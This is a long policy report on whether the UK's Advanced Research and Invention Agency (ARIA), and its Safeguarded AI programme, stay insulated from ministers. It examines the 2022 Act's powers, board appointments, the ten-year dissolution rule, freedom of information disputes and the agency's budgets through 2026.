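# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the political independence of arm's-length research agencies

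## What ARIA is and what its independence is meant to prevent

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high risk of failure but large benefits if it succeeds. Parliament created it through a 2022 Act, and it formally opened in January 2023. ARIA is an arm's-length body, meaning that the government funds it but ministers do not run it day to day. Its founders wanted it to be more independent than arm's-length bodies usually are, so ministers were to have no part in choosing its projects.

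ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme aims to find out whether AI systems can come with mathematical guarantees of safety. Few other funders backed that approach when ARIA took it up, so the programme is a fair test of whether a public agency can keep paying for research that no minister asked for.

### How research money normally reaches a laboratory

In Britain, the Treasury sets each ministry's budget. The ministry responsible for science passes a large part of its budget to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency since 2018. That ministry is UKRI's sponsor department, the department that funds and oversees an arm's-length body. *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (Waitzman, 2021), a House of Lords Library briefing, put UKRI's budget for 2021–22 at £7.9bn and described two routes by which UKRI money reaches researchers. Seven research councils,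 each with its own disciplines, award grants for particular projects. Research England, another part of UKRI, pays block grants to universities.

Under section 101 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, the Secretary of State (the cabinet minister in charge of the department) decides how much money UKRI gets and on what conditions. By convention, though, ministers do not choose between individual projects. This is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, whose committee reported in 1918. Parliament wrote a version of it into the 2017 Act, which says that decisions on research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review.

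The Haldane principle is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it protects decisions on individual proposals but leaves the total budget to ministers. Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a blog post written before the Bill became law in 2017, noted that people treat the principle as almost constitutional, yet the Bill at that stage did not mention it and let the Secretary of State give UKRI directions. A definition of the principle was added before the Bill passed.

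The chain also moves slowly. Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, described the delays to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2021 (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He said business cases and emails travelled between a research council, UKRI, the department and the Treasury for months. Everyone along the way could block a project, he said, and almost nobody could get one done.

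### Who wanted ARIA, and what they copied

Cummings was the agency's main political sponsor. By his account, Johnson came to his house on the Sunday before becoming prime minister in July 2019 and asked for help with Brexit. Cummings set four conditions, which Johnson accepted: finish Brexit, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity" and back an overhaul of central government. Nobody else was present, so the story rests on Cummings's word, but later policy is consistent with it. The Conservative manifesto that November promised an agency for high-risk research "at arm's length from government", and the 2020 Budget committed at least £800m.

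Cummings also told MPs that the Treasury tried in late 2020 to avoid an Act of Parliament. He said officials feared that if a law exempted one body from the usual rules, every other body would want the same exemption.

President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the US Department of Defense in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) credits research the agency funded with contributing to stealth technology and the internet. It also describes the "DARPA model" as a flat organisation that gives power to programme managers who serve limited terms. British ministers wanted those features for ARIA. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill Explanatory Notes*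 list long programmes under a single manager with wide autonomy, and a culture that tolerates failure. ARIA calls these managers programme directors.

DARPA works for the Pentagon and has one mission, national security. The government did not give ARIA an equivalent client. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, told the committee that Britain was not trying to re-create DARPA. The committee's MPs liked the idea of a new agency but called it "a brand in search of a product", according to *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is 'brand in search of a product'* (Dunton, 2021). They suggested a government department as its client and no more than two central missions. Salisbury (2021) objected that the plan overlooked defence's role in ARPA's development. The government still left ARIA's mission open.

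This choice probably both strengthens and weakens ARIA's independence. No client department can steer ARIA towards its own needs, but ARIA also lacks a powerful customer with a reason to defend it when money is short.

### Long research, short politics

According to Waitzman's summary of their report, the committee's MPs argued for independence because transformative research may take 10 to 15 years to produce results. They said the government would therefore have to guarantee long-term funding, and the agency must be free to pursue "novel and contentious activities without case-by-case ministerial approval".

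Responsibility for British science moved between ministries in 2007, 2009, 2016, 2023 and 2026, according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the latest move. A 15-year project that began in 2011 would have been under its fourth ministry by 2026. Each move gives ministers an occasion to rethink science policy. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) reports that when Andy Burnham's new government closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026, a former ministerial adviser took it as a sign that ministers wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

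In 2021, Kwarteng addressed this problem by saying that the Secretary of State would account to Parliament for how ARIA was governed, but would not set its missions day to day or direct money to individual projects. The Spectator's *Is this Dominic Cummings' biggest legacy?* treated the same independence as central to the reform, which let the chief executive choose research areas and projects without direction from ministers.

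The Haldane principle already kept ministers away from individual grants, but Cummings and his allies wanted a new agency because they also distrusted peer review and its paperwork. Cummings cited David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist whose work helped to start quantum computing. Deutsch had asked his original funders what would happen if he brought them the same idea now, and they told him he would have no chance. ARIA's design lets a programme director choose projects instead of a minister or a review panel. In its explanatory notes, the government expected at least some of the resulting projects to be ones that no other body would undertake.

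Unconventional AI safety research needs protection from both reviewers and ministers. Reviewers may find it odd, and ministers may lose interest in safety, or change what they mean by it, well before the research produces results. If few other funders back an approach, researchers who lose one grant may have nowhere else to apply.

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, is a recent example of how unsettled public bodies in this field can be. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026. In November the agency still had no leader and was moving closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). The parallel with ARIA is loose, because CAISI is part of federal AI oversight and does not fund long-range research, and the reports are evidence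 of turnover in its leadership, not of cancelled research.

Independence also has drawbacks, which MPs raised at the hearing. Katherine Fletcher asked what would stop the "tinfoil hat brigade" from fooling a handful of powerful people. Carol Monaghan asked how extreme freedom would avoid becoming extreme cronyism. Cummings replied that low-friction funders such as the wartime Manhattan Project had been less corrupt than bureaucratic ones, that perhaps a third of projects succeeding would be a good result, and that everything depended on picking the right people. That last answer includes no remedy for picking the wrong people, and it makes the agency depend heavily on whoever picks them. A minister chose ARIA's chair and first chief executive.

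### Four channels of influence

Ministers can still influence the agency even if they are kept out of project decisions. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) examined how exposed British arm's-length bodies are to political interference, and found that most depend heavily on ministers for funding and that ministers appoint almost all of their leaders. The weak points it lists range from legal foundations to freedom to publish. For ARIA, they reduce to four channels: law, money, appointments and public pressure.

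A government's most drastic means of control over an agency is legislation. With a majority in Parliament, it can amend or repeal the Act that created the agency. Ministers can also dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not until ten years after its Act was passed.

A government can also disrupt research less visibly, through funding, as happened to UKRI in March 2021, the month of the hearing on ARIA. On 17 March, two weeks before the financial year began, UKRI still had no budget for that year. The Chancellor had cut overseas aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of gross national income, and part of UKRI's research money came from the aid budget. Although no minister had singled out a project to cancel, the cut left a £120m gap between what UKRI had promised and what it had. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that the projects at risk had already passed scrutiny, and that UKRI now considered it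 unavoidable to terminate some grants.

A minister can also shape an agency's choices years ahead by deciding who runs it. In July 2022 the government named Matt Clifford, a technology investor, as ARIA's first chair and Ilan Gur as its first chief executive. The chair appoints later chief executives and the other executive members of the board, so a minister's choice of chair can affect many research decisions the minister never sees. Clifford's departure in September 2026, covered in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), gave ministers that choice again.

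People can put public pressure on an agency without having formal power over it. Members of the House of Lords cannot cancel an ARIA contract, but after criticism from the Lords, ARIA's second chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, publicly defended its partnerships with American investors and argued that keeping science firms in Britain was not ARIA's responsibility alone (*Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Such pressure may change nothing, or it may make an agency more careful about its next decision, which is much harder to observe.

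### How to judge whether independence held

Insulation is the degree to which elected politicians cannot, or in practice do not, change an agency's decisions. "Cannot" and "do not" are easy to confuse from outside. Pagel and colleagues compare Britain's arm's-length bodies to a castle with holes in its walls, which do no harm until someone attacks. A quiet decade is weak evidence of strong walls. So each case needs three questions:

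- Who could have changed the decision?
- Who tried?
- What happened?

After the aid cut of 2021, UKRI expected to end grants that it had chosen on merit. It kept its right to choose projects but could not pay for all the ones it had chosen. The Treasury and the sponsor department, which together set UKRI's budget, could both have changed this outcome. The Chancellor was trying to save money after the pandemic, and nobody is on record as trying to stop a particular piece of research.

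An agency's survival, budget size and freedom to choose projects are therefore separate, and it can lose one while keeping another. In Cummings's account, ARPA (now DARPA) survived but lost freedom. He argued that it became more bureaucratic in 1975 and afterwards found it much harder to fund work like the early internet. DARPA still exists and had $3.5bn to spend in 2021. Others would dispute the decline, and the Congressional Research Service still credited DARPA in 2020 with a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure. DARPA's budget and survival are not enough to settle that disagreement.

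### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 February 2021 | The Commons Science and Technology Committee reports on the proposed agency |
| 2 March 2021 | The government introduces the ARIA Bill |
| February 2022 | The Bill becomes law |
| July 2022 | The government names Matt Clifford as chair and Ilan Gur as chief executive |
| January 2023 | ARIA opens formally |
| February 2023 | Rishi Sunak's government creates DSIT, which becomes ARIA's sponsor department |
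| October 2023 | The first programme directors join |
| 2024 | ARIA launches Safeguarded AI |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the general election |
| April 2025 | The press reports that ARIA will fund small outdoor climate-cooling experiments |
| June 2025 | The Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, brings ARIA at least £1bn |
| 2025–26 | ARIA cancels the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI and later sets up a cybersecurity part |
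| February 2026 | Kathleen Fisher succeeds Gur as chief executive |
| May 2026 | The Guardian reports that ARIA has granted about £50m to US technology and venture capital firms |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham becomes prime minister |
| 21 July 2026 | The government announces DSIT's abolition; ARIA passes to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
| 7 September 2026 | The press reports Clifford's resignation as chair |
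| 8 September 2026 | The press reports Fisher's defence of ARIA's US partnerships |
| December 2026 | BIST is ARIA's sponsor department |

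## The ARIA Act 2022: the powers ministers gave up and the powers they kept

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022 and has only 14 sections and three schedules. The Act gives all its ministerial powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any cabinet minister with that title. A prime minister can therefore move ARIA to another ministry without asking Parliament, and three ministries have held these powers since 2022.

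### What ARIA may fund

Under section 2, ARIA may fund or carry out research in any science or technology, in the United Kingdom or abroad. It must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the country through economic growth, innovation or quality of life. This means ARIA must consider the national benefit, but it does not have to show that a given project will bring the country any economic return.

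Some peers wanted firmer wording. In the Lords debate of 14 December 2021, Lord Browne of Ladyton, who feared that foreign companies would end up with the profits from ARIA's inventions, won a vote by 166 to 153 on an amendment about intellectual property. Lord Ravensdale proposed that ARIA should give due consideration to Britain's net zero target. Neither clause is in the final Act. Either would have given a later minister, or a campaigner bringing a legal challenge, statutory wording to cite against ARIA's choices.

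Section 3 says that ARIA "may give particular weight" to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failing. This is mostly useful as a defence. ARIA's chief executive answers to Parliament for value for money, and the head of the National Audit Office audits the accounts. If most of ARIA's programmes miss their goals, the chief executive can reply that Parliament expected this. In its explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), the government predicted that ARIA would fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals. But section 3 does not stop a minister who dislikes a failed programme from reducing the next grant.

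Schedule 3 also exempted ARIA from the public procurement regulations of the time. The government wanted programme directors to be able to buy new scientific equipment quickly, without following the usual tendering rules.

### Orders and information

Ministers gave up the most power in section 5, which lets them tell ARIA how to do its work only if they consider it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". UKRI has weaker protection, since ministers can give it directions about how it spends its grants without any security test.

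A security direction is still a strong power. According to the explanatory notes, a minister could use one to make ARIA stop an activity or drop a partner, and ARIA must obey. The minister decides whether a direction is necessary, and the Act does not define national security. It also does not require the minister to publish a direction or tell Parliament about it. The department's reason, as Waitzman reports it, was that a minister might have to act "urgently and privately", for example after learning that a hostile party was seeking a link with ARIA. That is a sensible reason for secrecy in such a case, but the lack of a disclosure requirement means that a direction could exist without anyone outside ARIA and the ministry knowing.

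This exception probably leaves AI research more exposed to ministerial intervention than most of what ARIA funds, because governments already treat advanced AI as a security issue. A minister would struggle to justify intervening in research on methane sensors, for example, on the same grounds.

Under section 6, ministers can require ARIA to give them any information they need for their functions in relation to it, even if a confidentiality agreement covers that information. ARIA can withhold only what data protection law or legal privilege protects. It therefore cannot hide a programme from ministers, although access to information does not give them control over its projects.

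### Grants without a guarantee

Section 4 lets the Secretary of State make grants to ARIA and attach conditions, which can include repayment. The Act does not set an amount, a minimum or a number of years for this funding, although the MPs on the Science and Technology Committee had asked for a long-term guarantee. A minister could give ARIA nothing without breaching the Act, and ARIA would still exist in law.

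Ministers can attach conditions to ARIA's grants as well as decide the amount. Lord Callanan, the minister who took the Bill through the Lords, told peers that conditions are usually set out in letters to the agency and require it to follow the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*. But section 4 does not limit conditions to financial management. On a plain reading, a minister could offer ARIA its grant on condition that none of it went to climate research, or that a third went to defence.

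ARIA could reasonably argue that section 5 limits ministerial orders to national security, and that a minister who used a grant condition to give an order on other grounds would be evading that limit. No court seems to have considered this argument, and an agency that depends on annual grants has good reasons not to sue its funder.

UKRI is better off on this point, because the 2017 Act contains a version of the Haldane principle. ARIA's Act has no equivalent clause.

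### Who appoints the board, and who can remove it

ARIA's board has executive members, who work for the agency, and non-executive members, who oversee it. Non-executives must be in the majority. Schedule 1 has different rules for each group.

| Post | Who makes the appointment | What the Secretary of State can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Secretary of State | Remove the chair on any grounds the minister considers appropriate |
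| Other non-executives | Secretary of State | Remove them on the same terms |
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Sits on the board automatically | No power of removal from the board |
| First chief executive | Secretary of State | Remove on national security grounds |
| Later chief executives and other executives | The chair, after consulting the other non-executives | Refuse consent, or remove, on national security grounds only |

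The Act lets the Secretary of State remove a non-executive for missing meetings for more than six months, for being unable or unfit to do the job, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". The third ground makes the other two almost redundant. A court could still overturn a removal made for an improper purpose, but the minister does not have to show misconduct or get Parliament's agreement.

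Executives are much better protected from ministers. A minister cannot veto a chief executive over their politics or research interests. Each chief executive serves a fixed term of up to five years, with a maximum of two terms. Kathleen Fisher's term began in February 2026 and ends on 1 February 2031.

ARIA's board had 12 members on 31 March 2026, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*. Ministers had the right to choose seven of them (the chair and six other non-executives), and an eighth was the government's scientific adviser. The report also lists the chief executive among the members appointed by the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State did appoint Ilan Gur, the first chief executive, but under Schedule 1 the choice of Fisher belonged to the chair. The wording was most likely left over from earlier years.

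Ministers can change the board without dismissing anyone, by waiting for terms to end. Of the six other non-executives' terms, one ends in January 2028, one in January 2029, and four between January and April 2030. If the next general election comes at the last possible date, August 2029, the present government will fill the first two of those seats, as well as the chair's seat, which fell vacant in September 2026. Its successor could fill the other four within eight months of taking office.

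A minister who wanted a different kind of ARIA could not appoint a new chief executive but could appoint a new chair, who would choose the next chief executive. This route is slow but lawful, and outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from ordinary turnover.

Pay gives ministers a more direct way to influence appointments. The chair sets the pay and terms of the executives, and ARIA sets those of everyone else, but both need the Secretary of State's consent, and here the Act does not limit refusals to national security grounds. A minister who could not block a candidate for chief executive could, in principle, refuse to approve a salary that the candidate would accept. The same applies to programme directors, whom ARIA has to recruit in competition with technology companies.

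In September 2022 the Chancellor gave ARIA permission for ten years to pay 24 senior people above the level that normally needs Treasury approval. They include the chief executive and up to twenty programme managers, scientists and unit heads. Because the permission is an administrative decision, a later Chancellor could presumably reverse it without legislation.

### The ten-year rule

The best-known protection is in section 8. The Secretary of State may dissolve ARIA by regulations, a form of law that ministers draft under powers in an existing Act, but not within ten years of the ARIA Act's passing. Parliament passed it on 24 February 2022, so no minister can use this power before 24 February 2032.

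The period includes the general election of July 2024 and the one due by August 2029. A government elected as late as August 2029 would have to wait another two and a half years. The rule therefore stops an incoming minister from abolishing a predecessor's project with a quick order, as its drafters presumably intended.

The ten-year protection covers less research time than it seems to. It began 11 months before ARIA opened and about 20 months before the first programme directors arrived. Safeguarded AI, which started in 2024, is protected for roughly eight years. The committee of MPs had thought that transformative research might need 10 to 15 years.

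Once the date passes, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA must first consult it and anyone else the minister considers appropriate, but does not need their agreement. Both Houses must then approve a draft of the regulations, which they can normally accept or reject but not amend. The regulations could transfer ARIA's contracts to another body or extinguish rights under them. They could also compensate anyone who loses out as a result, but the Act does not guarantee this.

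Section 8 lets ministers abolish ARIA by regulations from February 2032. Until then, abolition requires an Act of Parliament. The section is usually described as protecting the agency, but it is also a power that ministers kept, because without it abolition would always have required an Act.

A government with a majority could also repeal the ARIA Act, including its ten-year rule, at any time, because no British Parliament can bind a later one. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 is a close precedent. It set five years between elections unless MPs met special conditions for an early one. In 2019 Parliament bypassed it with a short Act that needed only a simple majority, and in March 2022, a month after passing the ARIA Act, it repealed the 2011 law.

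The ten-year rule makes early abolition slow and public. Ministers would have to find time for a bill, defend it in both Houses and explain why they could not wait. That may be enough to protect a small agency that few voters have heard of. But a government could avoid the argument by leaving the Act alone and cutting the grant.

### What the framework agreement adds

The clearest promise that ministers will stay out of ARIA's research is in a separate document, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement*, which the department and ARIA agreed in February 2023 with the Treasury's approval. It gives ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research. ARIA, rather than ministers, decides its programmes, and people with the relevant technical expertise allocate money to projects. The agreement is the nearest thing ARIA has to a Haldane clause. Although both parties agree to follow it, its opening paragraphs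 make clear that it conveys no legal powers or responsibilities.

Some of the agreement's terms make ARIA's daily work much easier. Public bodies normally need permission for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", where "repercussive" means that it could create costs elsewhere in government. A funder of unusual research would need permission constantly, so the agreement provides that novel or contentious research should not count as novel or contentious spending. It also lets ARIA operate under a single business case, which the Treasury approves once instead of approving each programme separately. That freedom was tied to the 2020 funding settlement, so it had to be renewed or replaced when the settlement ran out.

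ARIA controls the timing and content of its announcements without political interference, but tries to give the department advance notice of large ones so that ministers can take part. The department can examine ARIA's performance before its formal ten-year review only with ARIA's consent. The agreement sets the formal review for 2032, the same year ministers gain the power to dissolve ARIA by regulations.

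Other terms give ministers opportunities to influence ARIA. Officials are to bring ministerial concerns about ARIA's activities to its board and ask for assurances that "appropriate action has been taken". The Secretary of State meets the chair at least twice a year. The director general for science, a senior official, assesses the chair's performance every year, and ARIA lists the same official as an observer at three of the board's four meetings in 2025–26. Any government would reasonably want to know how its money was being used, but a chair who knows that the minister can remove them may treat even a hint of concern as an order.

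The agreement can also include demands that Parliament did not put into law. According to the web page for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the department added a sentence in April 2023 asking ARIA to have regard to Britain's climate targets, without prejudice to its freedoms. Lord Ravensdale had sought something similar in the Act.

That is also the latest change on the public record. The agreement, which is in DSIT's name, is the fullest statement of ARIA's independence, but it is not binding. DSIT and ARIA were to review and update it by January 2026, but ARIA's annual report, which Fisher signed on 8 July 2026, still refers to the February 2023 version. The government announced the abolition of DSIT later that month and has since closed the department.

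### The fight over freedom of information

Ministers decided to leave ARIA out of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds and requires the body to provide it unless an exemption applies. The decision caused more argument than any other part of the Bill.

In a March 2021 policy paper, ministers argued that ARIA should not have to process freedom of information requests because it would have minimal administrative capacity. They said it would publish information on its own initiative instead.

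Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021) records both sides of the argument MPs had in committee that April. Virginia Crosbie, a Conservative, pointed out that UKRI received more than 300 requests a year and kept a team to handle them. She expected ARIA to attract more than its share. She also quoted Philip Bond, a professor who had given evidence to the committee, as saying that researchers find it easier to take risks if they do not feel they are under a microscope.

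Chi Onwurah, who spoke for Labour before Crosbie, told the committee that DARPA, which had a far larger budget than ARIA, had received only 48 freedom of information requests in 2019. DARPA's deputy director had told MPs that oversight was important to its success. Comparable agencies in Germany, Sweden and France were subject to their own countries' information laws. Onwurah added that a blanket exclusion was unnecessary because the Freedom of Information Act already had exemptions for research, commercial interests and confidences.

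Onwurah has the stronger case on the numbers. At UKRI's rate of requests per pound of budget, an agency with £200m a year would receive about eight. Even if interest in a new body made that five times higher, one part-time official could probably cope. Bond's point about the fear of looking foolish is harder to dismiss, because ARIA was meant to relieve that fear. But the existing exemptions would have covered much of what a nervous researcher wanted to protect.

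mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) made the critics' broader complaint. The law works by exempting kinds of information, and very few public bodies are explicitly excluded as a whole. The examples that mySociety, a charity that helps people make such requests, could find included the Queen and MI5.

The closest vote came in the Lords on 14 December 2021, on an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to put ARIA under the Act. It lost by 126 votes to 134, according to the official division list. The amendment would have passed if five peers had switched sides, although the Commons could then have reversed the result.

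Parliament voted without seeing the evidence behind the policy. A journalist at the news site openDemocracy had asked the business department for it in May 2021, but the department refused, arguing that ministers needed a private space to form policy. The Information Commissioner ruled against the department on 29 April 2022, two months after the Bill became law. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), he found an "apparent contradiction" in copying DARPA while dropping the openness that applied to DARPA, and he thought earlier disclosure would have helped the public debate. The department finally released the papers, and openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reported that experts said the papers confirmed how weak the government's case was.

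Labour's front bench supported the Clement-Jones amendment in 2021, but the party changed its position once in office. On 8 July 2025 Clement-Jones asked the Labour science minister, Lord Vallance, whether the government would now bring ARIA under the Act. Vallance, a former member of ARIA's board, said there were "no plans" to do so (Hansard, 2025). He defended ARIA as a small agency with unusual freedoms and warned against controlling it too tightly. The exclusion has therefore survived a change of governing party, which suggests that governments of both parties find it convenient.

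ARIA discloses everyone who receives programme funding, the transactions behind its running costs and the regional spread of its money. It also publishes externally audited annual accounts. Vallance told peers that ARIA released more than almost any other body in the world. The framework agreement, rather than any statute, requires the lists of recipients. Readers can see from these lists who received money, but not why ARIA turned down a rival applicant or whether a minister contacted the agency before the decision.

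One disclosure law, the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, does bind ARIA, because nobody excluded it. In August 2024 two journalists, Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin, asked for details of the grants in Scoping Our Planet, ARIA's £81m effort to improve climate measurement. ARIA replied that the details were not environmental information. It published some that October but kept to its legal position after an internal review. In February 2025, after the Information Commissioner had made his view known, it handed over the planned research outputs of 11 projects. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) found that ARIA had missed the legal deadline of 20 working days but could withhold some commercially sensitive details of two projects.

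Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025), by a former government information lawyer, called ARIA's argument ridiculous and blamed a reflex in central government against disclosure. The episode weakens the claim that voluntary openness is an adequate substitute for a legal duty, since ARIA gave full answers only after a regulator stepped in. But Vallance reported that ARIA had spent 300 hours on environmental requests in a few months, or about eight working weeks for one person. That is a real but modest burden for an agency that had 86 staff by March 2026.

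The regulations help with access to information about climate research but hardly at all with AI, so someone who wanted ARIA's internal papers on Safeguarded AI would usually have no legal right to them. It would be better to ask the sponsor department, which is covered by the Freedom of Information Act and can release what it holds about ARIA, including letters between ministers and the agency, subject to the usual exemptions. This route doesn't reach discussions that stayed inside ARIA, which is where any evidence that staff dropped an idea for fear of annoying a minister would be.

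### How far the law closes each channel

| Channel of influence | What the law prevents | What it leaves open | How far closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulations before 24 February 2032, or give it directions except on national security grounds | A new Act can amend or repeal the 2022 Act at any time; security directions can stay secret | Largely closed to a minister acting alone, open to a government with a majority |
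| Money | Nothing: no clause guarantees a budget | The size of grants and the conditions on them | Open |
| Appointments | After the first chief executive, ministers cannot choose executives, and can veto or remove them only on national security grounds | Ministers choose and can remove the chair and most other non-executives, and must consent to pay terms | About half closed |
| Public pressure | Critics cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get papers from ARIA itself | Ministers can raise concerns with the board; peers, MPs and journalists can criticise ARIA freely and request environmental information | Open, though critics have less to go on |

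## ARIA's budget through the 2024 change of government

The ARIA Act lets ministers pay ARIA as much or as little as they choose, so the agency's independence also depends on how much governments have paid it. The governing party has changed only once since ARIA opened. In July 2024, Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had created the agency. Labour kept ARIA and a year later promised it a larger budget. How much this shows about ARIA's insulation from politics depends on how much Labour could have saved by cutting it and why Labour did not.

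### The first £800m

In the March 2020 Budget, the Conservative government committed at least £800m to the new agency. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024) gives the period as the five years to 2025–26, an average of at least £160m a year. But ARIA did not open until January 2023, and its first programme directors arrived that October, halfway through the five-year period.

Spending was therefore tiny at first and then rose very quickly. These are cash figures:

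| Period | Total spending | Spending on research | Against plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 January 2023 to March 2024 | £8.6m | Little; most went on setting up and running the agency | Behind the original business case, because ARIA opened late |
| 2024–25 | £30.7m | £16.5m | £3.1m over a target of £27.6m |
| 2025–26 | £152.3m | £128.5m | £31.7m under a limit of £183.9m |

By the end of March 2026 ARIA had spent £191.6m, just under a quarter of the original £800m. It could not save up the rest, because British public bodies get permission to spend one year at a time, and unused permission ordinarily lapses. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) repeated an earlier warning that the late start had moved spending away from the original business case, and that future Spending Reviews would have to revisit the plan.

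The gap in 2025–26 was mostly expected. In January 2026 ARIA forecast that it would spend £150m that financial year, give or take £15m. ARIA does not try to spend up to its limit, because programme directors are supposed to stop weak projects and move the money elsewhere. That is a sensible way to run risky research, but leaving a sixth of its budget unspent also gives the Treasury an argument for reducing that budget.

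Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that contains Safeguarded AI, cost £2.3m in 2024–25 and £14.6m in 2025–26, about 11% of ARIA's research spending that year. The largest area, at £23.1m, was Nature Computes Better, which covers research into cheaper and more efficient computing hardware.

### Labour's choice in July 2024

After Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, ministers could have cut ARIA's grant that summer without breaking many contracts. The first projects in ARIA's main programmes began only that month, and the research agreements it had signed did not total £100m until October. They totalled £295m by the following March, so ARIA signed most of its early agreements under a Labour government.

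When Labour was in opposition, its main complaint about ARIA was the agency's exemption from freedom of information law. Labour kept the exemption after taking office, which left ARIA freer than the party had originally wanted.

The new ministers did make cuts elsewhere. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Peter Kyle, the Science Secretary, told peers on 5 November 2024 that he had inherited sizeable programmes for which his department had not received "a single penny". The best-known cut was an £800m supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which the government shelved in August 2024 and revived the next year. ARIA's headline budget was also £800m, but the Treasury had already approved its business case and allocated money to it. This suggests that ordinary Treasury approval protected ARIA at least as much as its special Act did.

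Research did well overall in Labour's first Budget, in October 2024. Kyle said in his opening statement in the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) that public spending on research and development was at a record of more than £20bn. DSIT's research budget rose by 8.5% in real terms. Labour's manifesto had promised ten-year research budgets "where appropriate", and Kyle said the Treasury supported the idea.

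A week later, ARIA's leaders gave evidence to the same committee. The transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024), records ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, thanking ministers and civil servants for giving the agency the freedom and independence it needed. An agency's chair would be unlikely to criticise its funder in public, but ministers also supported ARIA when they had no need to. In Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), Lord Vallance, Labour's science minister, told peers in July 2025 that the agency had made a tremendous start. He said the founders of ARPA believed other countries had failed to copy it because they kept their versions on "too short a leash", and that Britain should not repeat the mistake. Two months later the government gave Clifford a second term.

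Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as Science Secretary, was more guarded. In March 2026 Lord Drayson, a former Labour science minister, asked her whether it was in Britain's strategic interest for ARIA to fund inventions without securing control of the intellectual property or an economic return. Her reply, recorded in the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), did not mention ARIA's independence. She said that science was international and that some of the start-ups ARIA supported were already putting ideas into practice. She also said she understood the concerns and was happy to look at what more could be done to keep the best work in Britain.

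### The 2025 Spending Review

The June 2025 Spending Review gave ARIA at least £1bn. Chi Onwurah, who had criticised the ARIA Bill's secrecy on Labour's behalf in 2021, by then chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When ARIA's leaders appeared before the committee on 3 September 2025, she described the budget as £1bn over five years (transcript, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025).

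The review set capital budgets up to 2029–30, and nearly all of ARIA's budget counts as capital because the government classes research as investment. If Onwurah's five years are 2025–26 to 2029–30, ARIA has an average of £200m a year, a quarter more in cash than the original £160m. Consumer prices also rose by more than a quarter between the two announcements, so ARIA's average budget may not have grown in real terms. However, £200m a year is much more than ARIA had been spending.

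ARIA has already promised much of the £1bn to researchers. On 31 March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514.1m, of which £370.4m was still to be paid, including £202.9m within the next year. If the £1bn were split evenly by year, ARIA would receive £200m in 2026–27, slightly less than the amount due. Its budget may be less tight than that, because the yearly amounts need not be equal and many projects spend more slowly than planned.

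### How the money reaches ARIA

Clifford and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, explained the payment system to MPs at the September 2025 hearing. Together with ARIA's accounts, their answers give these steps:

1. Before a Spending Review, ARIA sends the government projections of its spending. Gur said the Treasury had examined them intensively. The review then sets budgets for several years.
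2. ARIA spends under its single business case, so it does not ask DSIT or the Treasury for permission to start each programme.
3. Each year, Parliament approves a limit on ARIA's spending as part of the government's Estimates, the annual request for money that ministers put to MPs.
4. During the year, ARIA "calls off" money, which means that it draws the cash down as needed. Its finance staff tell the department's finance staff what the money is for, but the department does not approve or reject programmes at this point.
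5. ARIA pays most researchers in arrears, after checking what they have spent.

Gur said that getting separate approval for each programme would be almost impossible because ARIA's plans change so often. He expected to turn down at least one of the six or seven programmes then in preparation, which would change when the money was spent. Under the usual system, ARIA could have to submit a new case to the department after such a change and wait again.

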